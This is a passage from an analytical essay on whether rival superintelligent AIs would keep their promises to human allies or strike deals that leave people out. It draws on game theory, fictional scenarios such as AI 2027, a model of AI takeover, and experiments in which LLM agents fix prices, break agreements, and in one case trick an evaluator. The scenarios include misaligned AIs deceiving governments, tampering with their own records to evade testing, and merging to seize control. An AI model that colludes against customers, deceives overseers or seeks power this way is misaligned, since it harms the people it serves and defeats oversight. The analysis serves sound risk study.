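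A model can even look accurate without capturing anything specific to the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models' predictions of personality scores often stayed close to the population average, which keeps the average error low because most people score near it. An unusual community would be a harder test because its members would be further from that average.

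Training a model specifically on human behavior improves its predictions. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and experimental results. Across 29 kinds of behavior, Chiron predicted individuals' responses with 50.4 percent accuracy, compared with 39.3 to 41.8 percent for leading general models. These figures aren't comparable with the survey results above because the questions were different.

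Chiron also simulated 15 experiments it hadn't seen in training, and got the direction of the effect right 90.5 percent of the time. Predicting the size of an effect was harder. Researchers often measure effect size as the gap between two groups' averages, in standard deviations, and by convention 0.8 is large. Chiron was off by 0.224 on average, while the general models were off by 1.254 to 3.895.

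Groups can be easier to predict than the people in them, because individual surprises tend to cancel out. If 1,000 people each have a 70 percent chance of coming to work and decide independently, there is a more than 95 percent chance that between 670 and 730 will come, though nobody can say which ones. The surprises don't cancel out if everyone follows one leader, because predicting the group is then as hard as predicting that leader.

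AI models are fairly good at predicting which way groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) tested a model trained on more than 12 million published sets of group answers from about 40 countries. It correctly predicted the direction of 84.3 percent of 382 differences between a group and its national average. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 scored 82.9 and 80.9 percent, and a simple statistical model scored 76.8 percent. Imam's company sells a product based on the trained model, but the Claude models did nearly as well without special training and were more accurate than Imam's model on new questions.

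Predicting the full spread of a group's answers is much harder. *SimBench* (2025) tests this across many kinds of question, and *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) reports a best score of only 40.8 out of 100. It also cites a review of more than 100 simulation studies, which found that models often get the direction of an effect right but are much less reliable about its size. An AI counting on human allies might therefore know that a bribe would tempt some of them, but not whether enough would stay.

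A superintelligence would presumably predict people much better than any of these models. A forecaster's accuracy can even exceed the rate at which people give the same answer twice. If someone says yes to a question 80 percent of the time, two of their answers will match only 68 percent of the time, but a forecaster who always guesses yes will be right 80 percent of the time.

If a superintelligence could forecast every human group, being predictable would no longer make any group special. But the AI would still foresee different behavior from different groups, and it would value those that were going to keep their agreements, even if they had never had a chance to prove it.

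### Promises that people can't check

People couldn't predict a superintelligence in return. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a company whose AI is not yet a superintelligence and could still be shut down. A reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both the AI and humanity. The AI offers to give people a large share of the future if the company lets it grow powerful enough to prevent this. If the AI would keep its word, both sides would gain from the deal. But the company can't tell whether the AI would keep its word, is lying, or is sincere but wrong about what it will want later.

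Accepting a deal with an AI has been compared to buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't tell the difference should pay only if there is more than an 80 percent chance that the car works. But that chance depends on the buyer, because dealers who can see which buyers know nothing about cars will sell those buyers the broken ones. Similarly, an AI that would keep a promise to someone able to check it might break the same promise to people, because it could predict that they'd accept the deal whether or not it would keep the promise.

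The AI could offer people tools for inspecting its mind, but people would have to know whether the tools worked. A sincere promise wouldn't be enough either, because the AI might change a great deal as it became more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made when they were four. A rival AI might be able to read the first one's code and warn people of a trick, but then people would have to trust the rival.

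This is less of a problem for small, repeated exchanges. People don't need to understand an AI's mind to see whether this month's food has arrived, and if it hasn't, they can stop working after losing only a month's pay. The group in the repeated game only needed to know what the AI had done in the last round. How an AI treated other groups would also be some evidence, though an AI planning one large betrayal would have good reason to behave well until then.

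Some promises can't be broken up in this way. People who had helped an AI win would most want it to keep them safe afterwards, when it no longer needed them. The AI could give them food, medicine or machines during the contest, but it couldn't give them that safety in advance.

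## Would rival AIs make deals that leave people out?

People can't check whether an AI will keep its promises, but other AIs might be able to. Rival AIs could then find it easier to make peace with one another than to recruit human allies, and people would lose the chance to play them off against each other. This is the main objection to the idea that rivalry would give AIs a reason to keep people.

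Yudkowsky raised the objection in a Twitter exchange with Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. D'Angelo asked why several strong AIs couldn't hold one another in check well enough for the law to survive. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences would form a "natural coalition" without mammals, because they could verify one another's intentions or jointly build systems they all trusted. On this view, any balance of power among the AIs would exclude people.

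D'Angelo compared the AIs to prosecutors and defense lawyers, who share a jargon and see far more of each other than of any client, yet the courts mostly work. Yudkowsky replied that all the lawyers together couldn't casually exterminate everyone else. Lawyers also need clients, whereas a coalition of AIs that could replace people wouldn't have that reason to protect them.

A settlement would change the result of the earlier illustration, in which an AI could keep, leave or clear away a human group. An AI with rivals kept a hard-to-destroy group, at a loss of 1, only because it would have lost 4 if a rival had gained the group. If the AIs agree not to recruit people, the loss of 4 disappears, and each AI ignores the group as a lone AI would. If the group is easy to destroy, the AIs can clear it away and share the resources.

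### Who gets to the bargaining table?

Rival AIs might reach such an agreement without reading one another's minds, because they could talk to one another far more than people could talk to them. Suppose people offer to help AI A attack AI B. Before they next speak to A, the two AIs may have exchanged thousands of messages. A can hint at the offer to win a concession from B. B then offers A a deal and prepares for an attack, which makes people's help less useful to A. People might not hear about this until the AIs had agreed.

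B can usually offer A more than people can, because fighting wastes resources. Suppose that with people's help A could take 10 units of resources from B, but the fight would use up 4 units on each side. A would gain 6, or 5 after giving people 1 for their help, and B would lose 14. If B gives A 7 to turn people down, both AIs do better than they would by fighting. Even if people helped for nothing, A would gain only 6 from fighting.

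Rival AIs don't have to like each other to make a deal that leaves people out. Oligarchs who fear one another can still exploit a country together, and colonial powers sometimes divided a territory between them without asking anyone who lived there.

People could partly make up for their slowness by having an AI negotiate for them, but they would have to trust that AI. They could also publicly offer to join whichever side treated them better. Because both AIs would already know about the offer, neither could gain by leaking it, but the offer wouldn't stop them from settling with each other.

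### Programs that read each other's code

A deal between AIs is useful to them only if they keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, each player does better by defecting, so neither can rely on the other's promise to cooperate. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the players can sustain cooperation if each submits a computer program that reads the other's code before choosing. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

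*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets −1. The simplest program that can sustain cooperation in this game is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Suppose AI B has submitted CliqueBot.

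| Program that AI A submits | What B's CliqueBot does | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | 2 |
| Always defect | Defects | 0 |
| Always cooperate | Defects | −1 |

If B submits CliqueBot, A does best by submitting it too, and the same is true in reverse, so both cooperate. In the ordinary game, A could gain by switching to defection because B's move would stay the same. Here, A can't defect without changing its code, and B's program would detect the change.

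CliqueBot is fragile, since it defects if the other program has even one extra comma. A sturdier program is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Critch, Dennis and Russell proved in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

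The reason is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a system of logic can prove that a statement is true if it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both DupocBots cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists.

DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, so no program can exploit it. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two meet, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so CupodBot gets −1. People who trusted a superintelligence until they could prove that it meant to betray them would be in much the same position as CupodBot.

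Programs that can read each other's code may still not cooperate. If both players submit programs that always defect, neither can gain by switching, so that is an equilibrium too. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that get only partial information about each other, such as when an AI knows little more about a rival than which company made it. The more the programs could learn, the more they cooperated.

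In this theory, a "program" can be anything that fixes what a player will do and that the other player can inspect, including a company's bylaws or a country's constitution. So a human group could publish the conditions on which it would cooperate, and AIs could read them. But people couldn't understand a superintelligence's code. If the group's rule was to cooperate only when it had proof that the AI would too, it would never cooperate. An AI that foresaw this would look for a partner that could understand its code.

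AIs that reasoned in the same way might not even need to read each other's code to cooperate. If you faced an exact copy of yourself in a prisoner's dilemma, you could expect the copy to choose whatever you chose, which would be a good reason to cooperate. Some theorists think that superintelligences would come to reason so similarly that each could treat the others like copies of itself, without exchanging a message. This route to a deal is much more speculative, because each AI would have to be confident that the others reasoned as it did without being able to check.

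### Merging goals

AIs might also make peace by combining their goals. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and guess what the other is hiding. Merging avoids some of this but makes it harder to get managers and staff to act in the owners' interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could create a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals.

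Dai described two consequences in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. AIs that could merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so Hanson's hope that the same laws would protect people's property would fail. And an AI that let people shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with an AI that didn't, so the AIs that were safest for people might lose out.

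Rival AIs may find it hard to combine their goals in a way they all accept. Suppose AI A wants paperclips, AI B wants staples, and they build a successor with 100 units of resources. If the successor gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and staples a weight of 0.4, it makes only paperclips, because it gets more value from each unit that way. B gets nothing, so B won't agree. If both weights are 0.5, the successor has no reason to prefer an even split to any other. The AIs might prefer a successor with a fixed rule to split everything evenly, even though that rule doesn't follow from any weighting of their goals. Dai (2008) made the general point in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* that two AIs might refuse to merge into an AI that was rational by the standards of decision theory, but agree to merge into one that wasn't.

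The problem is smaller if the first paperclips matter more than later ones. If the value of each product grows with the square root of the resources spent on it, a successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 spends about 69 units on paperclips and 31 on staples, which both AIs might accept.

### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast, includes a merger of this kind. In its "race" ending, an American company called OpenBrain ignores signs that its AI is misaligned, and the AI builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves its goals. China's leading AI, DeepCent-2, is misaligned too. In 2028 it realizes what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs have different goals, so they aren't "trivially allies", but they agree to support each other's interests against people.

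Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both countries build robot factories and weapons under their AIs' direction. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which the two countries will replace both AIs with a single one, Consensus-1. People think it will want both countries to flourish, but Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 have designed it as a compromise between their own goals. Consensus-1 has no rival, and in 2030, when people are in the way of its factories, it kills them with biological weapons.

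Each government in the story believes it has an AI on its side. The government's factories and army help that AI until the treaty, but the AI never has to give the government a share of the settlement in return.

*AI 2027* also explains how two AIs could replace themselves with Consensus-1 without trusting each other. They would install it gradually in both countries. If one AI broke the deal when the replacement was 30 percent complete, it would have to fight the 30 percent of its own country's hardware that ran Consensus-1, as well as all of the other country's hardware. If it had hidden some data centers, Consensus-1 would hunt for them. The deterrent gets stronger as the replacement proceeds. When only 1 percent of the hardware has changed over, an AI that cheats faces little extra opposition, so the AIs would still need some other reason to begin.

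A later story, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), has a happier ending. It imagines two misaligned AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, and an aligned one, Elara-3, which serves the United States. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have drones and biological weapons, but they put their chance of taking over at only 10 percent. They offer to leave the Earth alone in return for most of space. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. They too build a Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. Making its special chips takes most of a year, and for the first few months the world has to shut down about 90 percent of its AI hardware.

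People survive in this version because one of the negotiators cares about them and is strong enough that the others would rather not fight it. Elara-3 helps to overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes, which sided with the misaligned AIs Deep-2 and Agent-4 and learn too late that those AIs have betrayed them.

These are stories, and they aren't independent, since the second borrows Consensus-1 from the first. They are mainly useful for showing what a deal would require. In both, the AIs have to know their own goals well enough to build them into a successor, and they have to check each other's work.

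### Could the AIs trust each other?

*AI 2027 Response* doubts that Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could build Consensus-1, their joint successor. An AI's values are mixed in with the rest of its network, and extracting them might take an impractical amount of computing. If neither AI could be sure what the successor would want, they might prefer to fight, or to let a lottery decide which of them survived.

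A lottery needs enforcement too. Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of winning a war against B. The AIs could roll a ten-sided die instead, with B winning on a single number, and save everything the war would destroy. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway. B would then have to win both the roll and the war to survive, which would cut its chance from 10 percent to 1 percent, so B wouldn't agree to roll unless something forced A to accept the result.

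*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a short skeptical post, compares AIs reading each other's code with people reading each other's MRI scans. The comparison is fair for today's neural networks, where the code that matters is a vast list of numbers. Dai replied that AIs without clearly written goals could still negotiate and build a joint successor, probably much more easily than people could do anything similar. A superintelligence would be far better than people at understanding neural networks, but its rivals would be just as good at disguising theirs, and nobody knows which skill would improve faster.

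An AI might in some ways be harder to hold to an agreement than a person. Someone who breaks a contract has a body that the police can find, but an AI could hide a copy of itself and have the copy break the agreement years later.

Rival AIs also have reasons not to show each other their code. If B could read all of A's code, B could work out the smallest share A would accept and offer exactly that. The AIs might instead have a neutral program inspect them both and report only whether each would keep the agreement, but both would have to trust the program. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists private information and the difficulty of making credible commitments among the main sources of trouble between AIs.

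### Dividing the gains

Even AIs that trusted each other completely would have to agree on who got what. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains that when programs can read each other, almost any division can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure on its own. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma above meet many times. A could submit a program that cooperates in half the rounds, but only if B always cooperates. A would average 2.5 and B 0.5, which is still better for B than the 0 it would get if both always defected. But B could make the same demand of A, and if neither gave way, both would get 0. Greater intelligence would help the AIs see what they were losing, but it wouldn't settle which of them should give way.

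Human allies could affect this bargain even if the AIs never fought. Suppose A and B face the war in the earlier example, which would destroy 20 of 100 units of resources and leave the rest to the winner. If they are equally strong and make peace, each might get the 40 it could expect from fighting plus half of the 20 they save, or 50. Suppose instead that people's support would raise A's chance of winning to 60 percent. A could then expect 48 from fighting and B 32, so the same rule gives A 58 and B 42. People's support is worth 8 units to A, and it would be worth just as much to B if they backed B instead.

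This is a real weakness in the objection. People's support still has value while the AIs are negotiating a settlement, because the terms depend on what would happen if the talks failed. But it stops mattering once the AIs have carried out the deal. The AIs could also agree at the start not to court people, which would save them both the resources they would have spent on it.

### AIs that would rather deal with people

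If two AIs have strange goals, those goals might differ from each other as much as they differ from people's. Each AI would then have reason to prefer the other to people as a partner only if it expected better or more reliable terms. In the discussion of *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, the writer doubts that an AI could easily cooperate even with a near-copy of itself. The writer expects most AIs to end up working with or for some group of people, probably their creators or the people they work with most.

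People might also offer an AI safer deals than other AIs could. A government can promise an AI property and let it sue if the government breaks its word. AIs plotting to seize power would have no court to enforce their deals, and each would know that the others were willing to lie and break the law. They might turn on one another after winning, as revolutionaries often do. Any one of them could also report the others to people for a reward.

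But people would have to believe the informer. In the AI Futures Project story, the American government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other for misalignment. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the human scientists can't tell which to believe. People might also offer an informer too little. An AI that had few uses for extra resources might accept a modest reward, but one that wanted as much of space as possible would probably get a better offer from other AIs.

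People's prospects are better if many of the AIs care slightly about them. Suppose three AIs each give a weight of 0.9 to a separate goal of their own and 0.1 to people's welfare. If they merge on equal terms, the successor gives each private goal a weight of 0.3 and people's welfare 0.1. Under the square-root rule from the earlier example, it spends about 3.6 percent of its resources on people. If only one of the three cared about people, the share would be about 0.35 percent. The AIs might also find it natural to ally around people's welfare, since it would be the only goal all three shared. Some people therefore expect partly aligned AIs to form one alliance and the others to form a rival alliance out of necessity, much as the Axis powers did in the Second World War.

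However, this argument applies only to AIs that care somewhat about people. Indifferent AIs would not share such a goal, so whether they made deals that left people out would depend on whether they could rely on one another more than on people. Human courts and contracts would be most useful to them early on, but other AIs would probably become more reliable partners than people as AIs got better at inspecting one another.

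### What do today's AIs do?

Language models can already read simple programs well enough to play games of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84 percent when every name in the code was a meaningless string.

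They then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Before each of ten matches, a model could read the program its opponent had used in the previous one. Some models were told to cooperate without deceiving, some to deceive where it helped, and some just to score as highly as possible. Those told to deceive tried more tricks but did not substantially outscore their opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models soon stopped writing programs that analyzed the opponent's code and relied on simple strategies similar to Tit for Tat.

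Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if the more successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators and a population of deceivers were both stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the models that pursued only their score became dominant. Visible code therefore made cooperation possible but not inevitable, much as the theory predicts. But these were short programs that the models had written for a game. Two superintelligences would have to read each other's minds, which is far harder.

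Experiments on pricing test whether AIs cooperate without seeing each other's code. Two shops that keep their prices high instead of competing gain at their customers' expense, which is a small example of a deal that leaves people out. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which pairs of AI sellers based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods and could communicate only through those prices. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected the prices they set.

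*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) compares groups of AI sellers. The competitive price here is the one at which no seller would gain by changing its own price in a single round.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient AIs | 22% |
| Three patient AIs | 36% |
| Four patient AIs | 11% |
| Five patient AIs | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted AI | 10% |
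| One AI with more data and one with less | 7% |

Patient AI sellers colluded well in groups of two or three but hardly at all in a group of five, and they colluded less when they differed from each other. When a language model faced a simpler learning program that couldn't interpret its signals, collusion broke down completely. This is some evidence against a natural coalition of AIs, since rival superintelligences might differ a great deal. But superintelligences could discuss their differences, and human allies would matter most when there are only two or three rivals, which is also when collusion worked well.

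Matching prices don't always show that AIs have made a deal. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports a trial in which five buyers and five sellers, all based on GPT-6-Luna, traded for 20 simulated hours. The sellers could chat, and a simulated chief executive pressed them to raise their profits. All five asked the same price every hour. They kept doing so for ten more hours after the researchers removed the pressure and wiped the sellers' memories and chat, because the sellers read the public record of trades and matched it. But each seller had only one item to sell per hour and gained nothing by undercutting the others, so the trial didn't test whether any of them would keep to the shared price when undercutting was profitable.

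In a second trial, the researchers replaced one or both of two competing firms with a fresh copy of the model. The new copies started with prices above a monopoly's most profitable price. The replacement ended the firms' old understanding but left customers no better off.

AIs that can talk often make explicit deals. In *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, every model tested used a chat channel to form cartels in eight-round auctions, though nothing in the instructions suggested doing so. Duclaux and colleagues mention a case from outside the laboratory in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. If those agents all had the same goal, they would count as one AI in this report, and their cooperation would be little evidence of how rivals behave.

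The best-known tests of how rival models deal with each other come from the company Andon Labs. In its basic test, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there and raised the price of bottled water to $3.

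Later models varied in how much they colluded. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

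Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed in a vending machine simulation in July 2026. According to TechFeed, they knew that their rivals were AIs but not which ones. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

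The models were quick to propose deals at the expense of customers, who had no say in them, which fits Yudkowsky's objection. They were also quick to break those deals, as his critics would expect of rivals that can't verify each other's promises. The models knew they were in a simulation and had been told to make money, so they may have treated cheating as part of the game. They could also read only each other's emails, whereas superintelligences that could inspect each other's minds might keep the same agreements. Experiments with present models can't show whether superintelligences would have that ability.

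## How long would rivalry between AIs last?

Rivalry between AIs could end without any agreement if one AI disabled all the others. People would then lose whatever they had gained from being able to help one AI against another.

### The lag, attack and defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who tentatively think people would be safer with several AIs than with one, also modeled whether several would survive. In their model, two AIs each go through a takeoff, which ends once the AI pursues its goals on its own and can plan an attack or a defense. The leader then prepares an attack, and the follower prepares a defense. If the follower's defense isn't ready, the attack permanently disables the follower. Otherwise, the attack fails.

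The model uses four lengths of time. TT is how long takeoff lasts, LT is how far the follower's takeoff lags behind the leader's, AT is how long an attack takes to plan and carry out, and DT is the same for a defense. The leader can strike at time TT + AT. The follower starts later, so its defense is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader therefore wins if

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time cancels out, leaving AT < LT + DT. Because the follower starts later, it can lose even if defending is quicker than attacking.

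Nobody knows these times exactly, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each one an average and a standard deviation. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack 6 and a defense 3, the defense is ready 57 days too late on average. With standard deviations of 3 days for the lag and 1 day each for the attack and the defense, that gap has a standard deviation of 3.3 days, so the leader is almost certain to win.

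In the other example, the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 and a defense 3, so the defense is now ready 12 days early on average. The standard deviations are 3, 3 and 1 days, so the gap has a standard deviation of 4.4 days, and the leader has only about a 0.3 percent chance of winning.

The result can change quickly between these extremes. In the table, only the average lag varies; the attack time, defense time and standard deviations are the same as in the second example.

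| Average lag | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|
| 15 days | 0.3% |
| 20 days | 5% |
| 25 days | 32% |
| 30 days | 75% |
| 35 days | 97% |

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that attacking may be quicker than defending, at least in cyberwarfare. If a system has a hundred flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 99 percent chance that the defender hasn't fixed the one the attacker found. But if the defender finds and fixes all hundred, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. Developers could therefore help a follower by fixing flaws before its takeoff. AI can already help find them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

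Scarce resources could also help the follower. If an attack takes 100 days, a defense takes 50 and the follower is 51 days behind, its defense is ready after 101 days and the leader wins by a day. If a shortage of computing power makes attacking and defending take 50% longer but leaves the lag at 51 days, the attack takes 150 days and the defense is ready after 126, so the follower survives.

Human allies could make a similar difference. If an attack takes 30 days, the follower lags by 15 days and its defense takes 20, the follower loses. If people who guard its data centers or keep its power running cut the defense time to 14 days, it finishes a day before the attack does and survives. But once the defense is finished, no later attack in this model can succeed, so the follower no longer needs those people to protect it. Even if both AIs survive, people might be valuable as defenders for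 only a few weeks.

### What the result depends on

The model makes eight main assumptions, and some matter much more than others.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The leader can't defend and the follower can't attack | Very little, because the leader still tends to attack and the follower to defend |
| Both act as soon as they can | The leader may hold back if failure would be bad enough |
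| Each AI knows which of them is ahead | Both have more reason to defend |
| There are only two AIs | A single winner is less likely, because an attacker has to defeat every rival |
| A finished defense always works and an unfinished one never does | The more capable AI has better odds, so the course of takeoff matters |
| There is only one round | An AI that survives the first attack could lose a later one |
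| Neither AI knows what the other has chosen | The leader has to consider whether attacking would prompt a defense |
| The AIs can't avoid conflict by bargaining | The leader may keep an agreement if it gains enough from trade |

The harm from a failed attack can matter as much as the chance of success. Suppose victory is worth 100 to the leader and leaving its rival alone is worth 50. If a failed attack is worth 40, the leader attacks whenever its chance of winning is above one in six. If other AIs would punish a failed attack severely enough to make it worth −50, the leader attacks only when its chance of winning is above two in three.

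Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that a follower could buy peace. Its payments would make the leader stronger, and the leader could still attack later. This would be less of a problem if the AIs could make promises they could not break.

A real leader could also do more than attack and defend. It could buy up computer chips, persuade officials to restrict its rival, or sabotage the rival's research. Any of these might lengthen its lead, so the model may underestimate the leader's chances.

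### Could rivalry last indefinitely?

In 1950 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that by 2000, unless something unforeseen happened, people would be extinct, reduced to barbarism or living under a single world government. None of these happened. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, and neither found a reliable defense against the other's missiles.

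The lag, attack and defense model leaves out this kind of stalemate because it assumes that an AI that loses can't hit back. Two AIs that had hidden copies of themselves and weapons in many places might deter each other for a long time. But the stalemate would end if one learned to find all the copies, and superintelligences might make such discoveries much faster than people have.

Rivals have often absorbed one another over longer periods. The Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 states in 1648, and about seven countries now cover most of the same territory. Even if rivalry between AIs had just a 2 percent chance of ending each year, it would have about an even chance of lasting 34 years but only a 13 percent chance of lasting a century.

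However, the risk might fall over time. If it started at 2 percent and fell by a tenth every year, rivalry would have about an 82 percent chance of never ending. The risk could fall if AIs spread so far into space that none could attack all the others at once. But people who stayed on Earth might no longer matter much to the outcome of a rivalry on that scale.

### How close are the leading developers?

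No company currently has a clear lead. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first place in November 2026 (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a one-point lead equaled about 26 days of progress. But the margins of error on earlier scores were around five points wide, so models that tied could still be weeks or even months apart.

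The lead also changes often. PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another combined measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. Fable 5.2 reached that score at its maximum setting. At the next setting down, the leading models tied at 62, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026).

Combined scores can hide large differences in particular abilities. The table gives results from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026), which compares Anthropic's newest model with Gemini 4 Carbon and the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

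| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Business workflows | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Scientific research | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| Controlling a simulated robot | 64.9% | 29.8% | – |

Anthropic's previous model scored only 27.6 percent on the robot test. So two AIs could be equally capable overall while one was far ahead at a skill that would decide a conflict, and a single release could create that lead.

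Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In September, a Mozilla report had put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

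The sizes of these gaps depend on the tests used to measure them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to judge models from different years by one fixed set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the time when it was made. Raschka used an index designed for comparisons over time, but notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

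If the gap between takeoffs were also 93 days and a defense took 3 days, an open-weight AI would survive only if the leader's attack took more than 96 days. Two tied AIs would have almost no lag, so the outcome would depend on whether attacking or defending was quicker. But the lag in the model is between takeoffs, which may be very different from the gap between products today.

### Could a small lead grow?

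A lead of a few weeks could matter much more if AI sped up AI research. Bostrom gives the example of two projects six months apart. Each takes nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore has strong superintelligence after twelve months, three months before the follower's AI does most of the work of improving itself.

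The follower in Bostrom's example is always six months behind, but the difference in ability becomes enormous. Suppose two AIs are 60 days apart and some measure of their ability keeps doubling. If it doubles once a year, the leader is about 12 percent ahead. If it doubles every 30 days, the leader is four times as capable, and if it doubles every 10 days, the leader is 64 times as capable.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model leaves this out because only time matters in it. They reply to Bostrom that the shape of takeoff doesn't change the attack time, the defense time or the lag. But they accept that the shape would matter if a more capable AI had a better chance of winning a fight, which seems likely.

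The lag could also grow. A company that kept its best AI for its own research, instead of selling access to it, could use that AI to build the next one before its competitors had anything similar. Or the lag could shrink, because a follower can copy ideas that the leader had to discover.

Some evidence suggests that AI is starting to speed up research. The newsletter Latent Space reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considered GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. Building software is a large part of AI research, and Fable 5.2 wrote a working operating system prototype in eight days by coordinating more than 1,000 agents.

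Measured progress was steady until recently. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 on Epoch AI's index in September 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161. The increase was about 14 points a year. Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November, so the score rose at more than twice the earlier pace. This may be the beginning of an acceleration, but a few months is too short a period to tell.

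Other evidence suggests that AI can't yet replace researchers completely. Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Research may also get harder as the easier discoveries run out. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

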